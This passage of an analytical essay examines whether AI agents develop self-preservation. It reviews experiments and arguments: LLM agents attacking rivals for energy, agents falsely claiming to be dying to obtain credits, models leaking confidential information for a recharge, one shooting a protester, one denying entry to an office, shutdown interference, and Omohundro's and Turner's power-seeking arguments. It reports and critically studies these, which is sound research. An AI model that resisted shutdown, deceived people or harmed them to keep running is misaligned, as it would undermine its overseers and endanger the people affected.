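| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

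### The effect of one added sentence

With the "game" prompt, which added only the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression under the ordinary prompt may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. If it had attacked because killing was a good move in a game, telling it that it was in a game shouldn't have deterred it.

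On the story reading, GPT-4o was following the scene it had been given. The added sentence changed only the sort of text the model was continuing. The agents had the same amount of energy, an attack would gain them just as much, and the same thing happened when their energy reached zero. But stories about two starving strangers with no food in sight often end in violence, and a player in a simulation has less reason to be desperate.

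A supporter of the survival reading could reply that people also behave differently when they know they're playing a game. Someone who would fight over food in a famine wouldn't fight over a board game, because nothing is at stake. But this reply works only if GPT-4o took its life to be at stake under the ordinary prompt, in a world that consisted of a list of coordinates. In fact, it had as little to lose as the Lausanne robot, since removing an agent from the grid did nothing to the model that controlled it.

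The story reading has its own weakness, because it can explain almost any result afterwards. If the attack rate had risen, someone could still have said that GPT-4o was following the story, since players kill each other in plenty of games. To be useful, the story reading has to predict something in advance. For example, an experimenter could keep all the rules but call the energy "points" and say that an agent with no points leaves the grid. The story reading predicts fewer attacks in that version, because the scene would no longer involve starvation. Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" and found similar behaviour, but the agents were still starving in that version.

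The evidence for the fall is also weak. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under one prompt and one of six under the other. Of the 924 ways to distribute six attacks over twelve trials, 74 put at least five in the same condition, so a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The sentence made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper is inconsistent about Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table of results, that model's attacks disappear under the game prompt, but in the text they disappear under the ordinary one.

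Even so, the story reading seems to explain GPT-4o's behaviour better, because it assumes only that these models are very sensitive to how someone sets a scene, which we already know.

Some experiments use prompts that are likely to make a model invent a hidden self. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), the researchers describe a scenario to a model and offer it two choices. They ask for the "superficial" thoughts it would show to users and its "true inner thoughts", with a choice resulting from each, and they count the answer as self-preserving if either choice protects the model's existence.

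Newer models may also recognise the scene as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined internal signals from Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, these signals suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying very little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. An experimenter who gives a current model a dying battery also has to work out how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour.

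### Treasure behind a lethal zone

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When the only path led through poison, and the researchers warned that an agent stepping on it would "die soon", four models obeyed in a third of trials. GPT-4o spent an average of 11 steps hesitating near the edge.

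Masumori and Ikegami see this as self-preservation taking priority over the task. But the experiment isn't a clean version of the fourth test, which requires that protecting oneself no longer serve the task. An agent that dies on the way can't collect any treasure, so one that cared only about the treasure might also refuse to cross. The models that always obeyed got an average of 6.7 steps north, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they probably died well short of the treasure. Their "compliance" therefore reflects obedience more than success at the task.

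A better version would use two kinds of poison, one that kills the agent before it can reach the treasure and one that kills it just afterwards. An agent that values survival only as a means to the treasure should refuse the first and accept the second, while an agent with a survival goal should be reluctant to accept either.

If a self-preservation drive explained the results of both experiments, the same models should have killed for energy and avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both. But Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials and walked into lethal poison every time someone told it to, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and usually stayed out of the poison. These models seem to have responded to the particular situation rather than acted from a general concern with staying alive.

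### A simulated town where recharging costs money

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* publicized a much longer experiment. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), at the company Emergence AI, describe the study in *Emergence World*. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents, homes, a library, a town hall and more than 120 tools. In four of the towns, a single model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had a mixture of models.

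Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the researchers warned the agents, "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". Recharging at home cost credits, and each agent started with only three. It could earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on grants. It could also ask for credits or steal them.

Unlike the agents on the grid, these had instructions to survive, since the researchers listed living as part of the agents' "ultimate goal". An agent that recharged was doing what it had been told. The same is true of *The Energy Society* (2026), in which agents are told that survival is their primary motivation. In that simulation, unlike in the Lausanne arena, an agent uses energy for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so even thinking about how to replenish its supply uses some of it.

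Even with these instructions, many of the agents died. All ten survived in both the Claude and Gemini towns, but only three did in the mixed town. All the Grok agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules but failed to do what they needed to survive, and Gizmodo reports that all ten died within a week. The Lausanne robot managed its charge better than they did with a network of 102 numbers, although it never had to earn money for its energy.

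There is little support for the headline's claim that the agents turned to crime to survive. The Claude town recorded no crimes and the Gemini town recorded the most, yet everyone survived in both. The Grok town had 183 crimes in its four days, according to Fortune (2026), and nobody survived. Theft was the only crime that could pay for a recharge, but only 24 of the 237 violations recorded in the mixed town were thefts. Most of the rest were arson and physical aggression, which didn't restore any energy. However, the researchers had told the agents that punching and intimidating people could raise another of their needs, "influence", while adding that violence was criminal. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) also lists self-deletion among the harmful behaviours in the experiment, which is even harder to explain as an attempt to survive.

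The agents' pleas for help may be the most revealing result. Many told their neighbours that they had no credits and were about to shut down. Akkil and colleagues checked these claims against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 false ones in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude figure comes from only a few episodes, because the same lie told to five neighbours counted as five false claims.

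Lying to get energy is a new means to an old end, which the second test is meant to detect, but it may not be a survival strategy. One agent in the Grok town had about 15 credits when it announced that its energy was at 0% and it was dying, yet it never recharged. An agent that wanted to stay alive would have gone home and spent a credit. This one may have come to want credits for their own sake, like the maze agent that collected useless keys, or it may have been playing the part of someone in need.

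The results cover one representative run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs were broadly similar. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best. They also gave the agents colourful roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose job was to create conflict, so some of the trouble was built into the experiment.

### A robot that could not dock

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a real battery-powered robot and asked them to help deliver butter around an office. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, which has a wheeled iRobot base, a camera and a laser scanner. The model chose high-level actions, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo, checking the battery or docking, and ordinary software carried them out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people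 steering the same robot completed 95%.

During setup for the experiment, the robot's battery ran low and its charging dock stopped working. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot and had been instructed to dock it. It tried, then reported that the attempt had timed out and that the battery was at 19% and not charging. It suggested checking that the dock had power and was in clear view, and asked for help.

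Claude did better than any of the evolved robots on the third test, noticing that charging no longer works. The Lausanne robot stayed on its dead charger until its battery was empty. Claude recognised the fault after one attempt and proposed the only remedy available, since it couldn't repair the dock. But a battery tool showed Claude directly that it wasn't charging, and Claude's training data presumably included many troubleshooting guides.

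The program kept sending back the same instruction to dock. After more than 20 rounds, the model was producing pages of comic despair. It diagnosed itself with "docking anxiety", quoted the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wrote a musical about the failed docking attempts, with reviews from invented newspapers.

The text, which Sharrock and colleagues describe as a "complete meltdown", reads much more like a story than like panic about running out of power. It is a pastiche of what people have written about robots breaking down, and none of it helped the robot get power. Repeating the failing instruction may also have mattered more than the battery. Nobody seems to have tested this by sending a model the same failing instruction more than 20 times with the battery full.

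The researchers couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but it produced nothing like the earlier monologue.

The episode gave Sharrock and colleagues the idea for a stress test. They ran the battery down, made the model believe that its charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but gave away the laptop's exact location. In the same message, it said that it would soon head to the dock to recharge, so it apparently wasn't taking the broken charger into account. Sharrock and colleagues don't report making the same requests with a full battery and a working charger, so we can't tell whether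 low energy affected either answer.

The researchers also came across a small version of the fifth test, which concerns other threats to the robot's operation. At first, the models drove the robot down the stairs. Once the researchers told them that they were controlling a robot with wheels, they began to avoid stairs, although a model sometimes drove too close while trying to photograph them, and the robot fell. So a model could protect its robot from a danger that no ancestor had faced, once it knew what kind of robot it was controlling. This is far more flexible than anything the evolved robots did. It doesn't show that the model minded falling, because avoiding falls also helped it deliver butter.

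### Text answers and robot behaviour

The *Butter-Bench* scores are already out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026, language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score in Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs. In a test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), current models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks.

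No published test seems to have given these late-2026 models a robot whose battery can run out, and the closest experiments involve other kinds of pressure. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) had models control a simulated delivery robot. As on the grid, behavior varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

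Asking a model what it would do with a low battery is much easier than running a test, but its answer may not predict its behaviour. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a collaboration with Anthropic, tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these figures aren't estimates of how often such things would happen in real homes.

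Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the gap to models failing to understand their surroundings. A model with a low battery could go wrong in the same way. It might write that it would calmly ask for help, then drive past a working charger because it didn't recognise it. Or it might write that it would do anything to survive, then make no such effort. The denials about the office are a different kind of failure, since the model had some idea of what it had done. To learn how a model treats its energy supply, an experimenter would need to test it with the same failing charger in a written scenario and in a simulated robot, then repeat both tests with a full battery.

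## What recharging robots show about self-preservation in AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Someone who expects such agents to resist shutdown could cite the Lausanne robot in support:

1. Robots came to keep themselves charged although their score didn't ask for it.
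2. This happened because only a running robot could score.
3. AI agents, too, can achieve their goals only while they are running.
4. So AI agents will come to preserve themselves.

If the argument is correct, an agent will develop a survival goal from almost any goal that takes time to achieve, even if nobody gives it one.

The claim about the robots is true, although the experimenters gave the Lausanne robot a lot of help. This help doesn't rule out something similar in AI agents, because an agent that can read its operator's files and email may have far more information about threats to its operation than the robot had. The rest of the argument has larger gaps.

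### When training favours staying on

Recharging helped the robots score, but its usefulness alone would not have made them recharge. Selection also needed trials that ended early, during training, because of something the robot did or failed to do. The size of the effect depends on how often this happens:

advantage of preventing a stop = share of training runs with a preventable stop × score saved each time

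In the earlier example, a robot that recharged scored 0.56 and one that didn't scored 0.20. The battery drained in every trial, so recharging raised the average score by 0.36. If the battery had drained in only one trial in a hundred, the average gain would have been 0.0036, which random variation between trials could easily hide. If it had never drained during training, recharging would not have raised the score, even if the battery were certain to drain afterward.

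The stop also has to be preventable, as the 150-step limit in Lausanne was not.

The training of today's agents meets these conditions only in part. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its predictions cannot end that training early. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a run typically ends when the model gives its answer or reaches a limit on time or length. An agent can end its own run before finishing the task, and so get no reward, by crashing the program it is working in or using up the length limit. Reinforcement learning of this kind probably favours habits that keep a run going, and these are the closest equivalent to recharging.

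A person switching the agent off is a different kind of stop. Reinforcement learning can directly favour resistance to it only if it happens during training and the agent loses reward that it could have kept by resisting. Companies publish too little about their training tasks for outsiders to be sure that this never happens.

An agent might also learn to resist shutdown less directly. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. If developers reward a model mainly for correct final answers, it may learn to get around obstacles, even when that means ignoring some of its instructions. Such a model might treat a shutdown as another obstacle, even if it had never encountered one in training. This habit would be broader than driving to a lamp to recharge, but it would protect the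 task rather than the agent. We would therefore expect the agent to let anyone switch it off once the task was finished.

Selection could also act on AI systems after training. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) complains that people who discuss catastrophic AI risk pay surprisingly little attention to natural selection. Pests and antibiotic-resistant bacteria have become harder to kill because the survivors reproduce, which in bacteria involves no planning. AI systems would evolve this way only if they copied themselves with variations while people tried to delete them. At present, developers decide which models to keep and build on, and they have good reason to drop one that resists them.

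In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which he describes as non-negotiable drives tied to self-preservation, with the narrow, context-dependent goals of programmed systems. The Lausanne robot doesn't fit this contrast very well, because what it evolved was also narrow and context-dependent.

### How long an agent needs to keep running

Many goals require an agent to keep running, but often only for a while. An agent whose sole aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible gains nothing from staying on once the milk has arrived. The value of staying on depends on how much of the task remains, as it does for the robot that should let its battery run flat near the end of a job.

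A company can also run many copies of one model, so if an operator stops one copy, another may be able to finish its work. The Lausanne robot could raise its score only by driving further itself, but an agent whose goal is to get a job done, no matter who does it, has less reason to avoid being stopped.

Even where an agent does need to keep running, the conclusion goes well beyond what happened in Lausanne, where selection produced one habit that dealt with one threat. At most, this supports the claim that an agent may acquire a habit that deals with a threat that repeatedly reduced its reward in training.

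### Habit, planning and imitation

An agent could still come to protect itself in other ways. It might work out that it needs to keep running to complete its task, or it might copy the behaviour of people and fictional machines that fight to stay alive. These routes have different requirements and would lead to different changes in behaviour.

| Route | What it requires | When the behaviour should stop |
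|---|---|---|
| Habit fixed by selection or reward | Training in which the agent could prevent a costly stop, or get past similar obstacles | When the cues it depends on are missing |
| Means worked out by planning | A goal, and a forecast of how shutdown would affect it | When staying on no longer helps the goal, or costs too much |
| Imitation of human text | Training text in which characters resist death or shutdown | When the same situation no longer resembles such a story |

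Recharging robots are evidence only for the habit route. The Lausanne robot was not trained on stories, and the tests give little reason to think that it planned. A planning agent could avoid an off switch as soon as it learned what the switch did, even if no off switch had ever lowered its score in training. The robot's narrow recharging habit is therefore no evidence that planning agents would preserve themselves, or that any self-preservation they showed would be equally narrow.

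The evidence for imitation comes from language models. In the grid experiment, a model attacked its neighbour much less often when it was told in one added sentence that it was playing a game. Chin also reports that Anthropic trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test where it faced replacement. We would expect this if the model had been following a story about a dangerous machine and then learned a different one. But the training could also have changed the model's values, and a planning agent with different values would also make different choices.

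### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the best-known case for the planning route at a conference in March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. His argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, or on whether the system uses neural networks, logic or genetic algorithms.

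Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen is very bad for that goal. The robot will therefore try to avoid being turned off. Omohundro also predicts that it would break into other machines to copy itself and would steal resources, because these actions lead to more chess.

In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because, he says, they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These drives are patterns he expects in the plans of any capable system, unlike a rat's drive for salt, which is a state inside the rat.

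The argument depends on the agent having consistent preferences. Omohundro supports this assumption with the expected utility theorem from economics. According to the theorem, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it gave every outcome a numerical value and chose the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles.

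He then explains why AI might become more consistent than animals. Competition and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, whereas a system that examines and improves itself can look for every weakness it might have. The Lausanne robot fits his account of evolution, since selection protected it against the one danger that kept ending its trials. That makes it a poor example of the self-improving systems he was warning about.

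His argument leaves out the cost of resisting. For a robot that values only winning at chess, we can write

gain from resisting = chance that it works × wins still to come − wins given up by resisting

Suppose resistance has a 20% chance of working and takes up time in which the robot could have won 3 games. If the robot has 100 wins still to come, resisting gains it 20 − 3 = 17 wins on average, but if it has only 10 to come, resisting loses it 1. Now suppose the robot also values its owner's instructions and counts disobedience as equal to losing 50 wins. Resisting would then leave it the equivalent of 33 wins worse off, even with 100 wins still to come.

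This is compatible with what Omohundro says, because valuing instructions is one way to counteract the drive. But we can't use the argument to predict what an agent will do until we know what else it values. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following the logic, while some members of his audiences stood up and screamed at him. The logic holds for a robot that values only chess, and most of the disagreement is about whether real agents will be like that.

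### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals or whether people were projecting human motives onto machines. They studied agents in a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations, or states, an agent can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked which actions would be optimal under most possible reward functions.

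Suppose an agent can either switch off, which is permanent, or enter a building with three rooms and settle in whichever it likes. We assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places in some order. In the long run, the agent does best by settling in the place worth 4. There are 24 possible orders, and "off" is worth 4 in only 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. In general,

share of orders in which switching off is best = 1 / (other places to settle + 1)

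With 99 rooms, switching off would be best in only 1% of orders.

The theorem covers much more complicated maps, including ones where actions have uncertain results. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set plus something extra, an agent that maximises its average reward will usually do best by ending up in the larger set. "Usually" here means under most of the ways of rearranging any given reward function among the states. Permanent shutdown is a single long-run outcome, so it usually isn't the best option for such an agent.

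Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen permanently, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

They describe staying on as seeking power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure power by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state under many different reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, being stuck in one place is worth 1/2 on average, while a free choice between two is worth 2/3 because the agent can take the better one.

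The theorem applies only to optimal agents in finite environments. It also counts reward functions without accounting for how likely each one is, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good one. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

The Lausanne experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, which is about how an optimal agent would act under many different scores. Floreano and Mondada used a single score and a controller that was not optimal.

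Later work has tried to extend these results from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. One example is Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who consider all the goals that would fit an agent's training. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Roughly, if training never included a shutdown, it doesn't determine how good or bad a shutdown would be under the agent's goal, so we can apply the counting argument to all the goals that fit the training.

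*The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems try to maximise their reward. The evolved robots are a clear example of systems that don't, since they had no access to their scores.

### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical result using similar methods in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and treats those desires as a random draw from all possible desires. If Sia faces a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would protect her life.

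This seems to conflict with the example of the three rooms, but in that example Sia would have a further choice to make after staying on. Gallow agrees that random desires favour actions that leave more choices for later. He also finds that Sia will tend to keep her present desires and choose actions that leave less to chance, but he finds no general tendency to survive, acquire resources or improve herself.

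The tendencies Gallow does find can conflict. Staying on may give Sia more choices, but it may also make the future harder to predict, especially if she is a new and disruptive presence. Gallow told one commenter that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in the example they gave. Sia might also care about how she spends her time. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may prefer not to stop to deal with humanity.

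In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. One of his objections is that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of seeking that much power. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether agents will preserve themselves.

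Thorstad separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the law. Gallow makes the same distinction, noting that he would find a billion dollars useful but isn't going to spend his life trying to make it.

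This is the main weakness in the inference from robots to AI agents. In Lausanne, staying on was useful, so selection favoured behaviour that kept the robot on. An AI agent will try to stay on only if its training favours doing so, or if it works out that staying on would help and decides that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

Thorstad also offers a counterexample to the counting argument. It replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the building still has three rooms, and all twelve places have different rewards, the best place is in Dreamland in three quarters of the possible orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should choose to go to Dreamland.

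A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But he argues that if the agent treats nine dream states as one, we can no longer predict its choice from the number of states, as the original argument about shutdown did. He seems right that counting alone can't settle the matter. The objection is much weaker against Omohundro's argument, which starts from a particular goal, because a chess robot has no reason to go to Dreamland if there is no chess there.

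Thorstad's last objection is that we can't learn what an agent will actually do by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming one. Similarly, training doesn't choose an AI agent's values by shuffling them at random.

Krakovna and Kramar's work partly answers this, because it considers only goals that fit the agent's training. How well it does so depends on how many goals fit. Thorstad is optimistic because language models already understand human morality fairly well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. That is modest evidence, since models that answer well in written scenarios sometimes behave worse when they control a simulated robot.

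### Assessments from 2026

Several organisations have found in staged tests that some AI models interfere with their own shutdown. How often this happens varies widely with the model and its instructions. Recent assessments differ on what leads the models to do this.

Chin, writing in August 2026, describes self-preserving behaviour in AI agents as a side effect of pursuing goals, not a survival instinct. A capable agent that knows about a threat to its task and has the tools to remove it may do so without caring about its own existence. Chin connects this with the persistence developers want, since an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects. But an agent that persists through everything may treat a human correction as another setback.

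Chin's account is plausible, but it combines two explanations. An agent that works out that it must keep running to finish its task is planning, while one that learned to push past obstacles from thousands of coding problems may be acting from habit. The account doesn't show which of these happened in the tests, or rule out imitation.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious in their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently scored studies on whether each measured the right thing, covered it fully and had findings that would apply outside the laboratory. Only two of the 19 studies dealt with self-preservation. Both found some evidence of it, and both scored "proceed with caution" on all three questions.

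Uuk and colleagues therefore rate self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which they intend as a description of the evidence, not a probability. Both studies used artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals, so we can't tell whether the models were preserving themselves as a means to a goal or reacting to the scenario in a simpler way, such as by playing a role or following instructions. In one study, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about a threat to the model's values. The model might have been following a habit or a story that depended on that cue, or it might have been planning, since a planning agent that didn't know about a threat would have no reason to act against it.

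The review probably isn't too harsh on the evidence for self-preservation, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention. But it covers only systems released up to mid-2025, which today's models have surpassed. Neither study looked for less obvious forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources well before any threat appears.

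Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) is much more dismissive, arguing that researchers' instructions had pushed models towards the behaviour that later frightened people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't work like that, and that someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to collect all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

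Mitchell's example is a good argument against the prediction that agents will pursue survival no matter what, but a weaker one against the modest version of Hinton's claim, because a person fetching coffee will still step out of the way of a car.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose work on autonomy and precarious systems came up earlier, told the magazine that an AI would need something like a living body to care about its survival. What a language model writes doesn't affect whether the model stays intact. The essay concludes that self-preservation can't be a subgoal and has to be a system's core goal. That may be true of caring about one's existence, but the chess robot can have self-preservation as a subgoal without caring about its existence for its own sake. It only needs to predict that it will win no games while switched off.

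### What each side can take from the robots

People who worry about AI agents can fairly cite the Lausanne robot as proof that a sub-goal nobody requested can arise with few resources, if "sub-goal" loosely means a reliable behaviour that serves something else. The experiment took one small robot, 102 numbers and ten days, and the behaviour required no language and probably no planning. If an agent can prevent something that often ends its training runs early, developers should expect it to learn to do so, whether or not the reward explicitly covers it.

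People who doubt that AI agents will preserve themselves can fairly reply that such behaviour can be narrow and tied to a cue. The same robot followed its lamp to a corner without a charger and ran out of power there. An agent that has learned to avoid one kind of interruption may not avoid other kinds, or even the same kind when it looks different.

Narrow behaviour can still do harm. An agent that copies customer records between databases, for example, might learn in training to restart the copying program whenever it stops, because it earns no reward when the program crashes. If an operator later notices that the records are going to a public website and stops the program, the agent will restart it. The agent has no goal of survival and would not stop the operator from switching off the agent itself, but thousands of records may be public before the operator thinks to do that.

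An AI system that only imitates self-preservation can cause similar harm. Mitchell, who thinks the apparent will to survive is an illusion, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role. A narrow self-preserving behaviour is safer only if people know what triggers it. Floreano had to move the lamp to confirm what the robot was following, and developers would need to run comparable tests on an AI agent before anyone relies on it.
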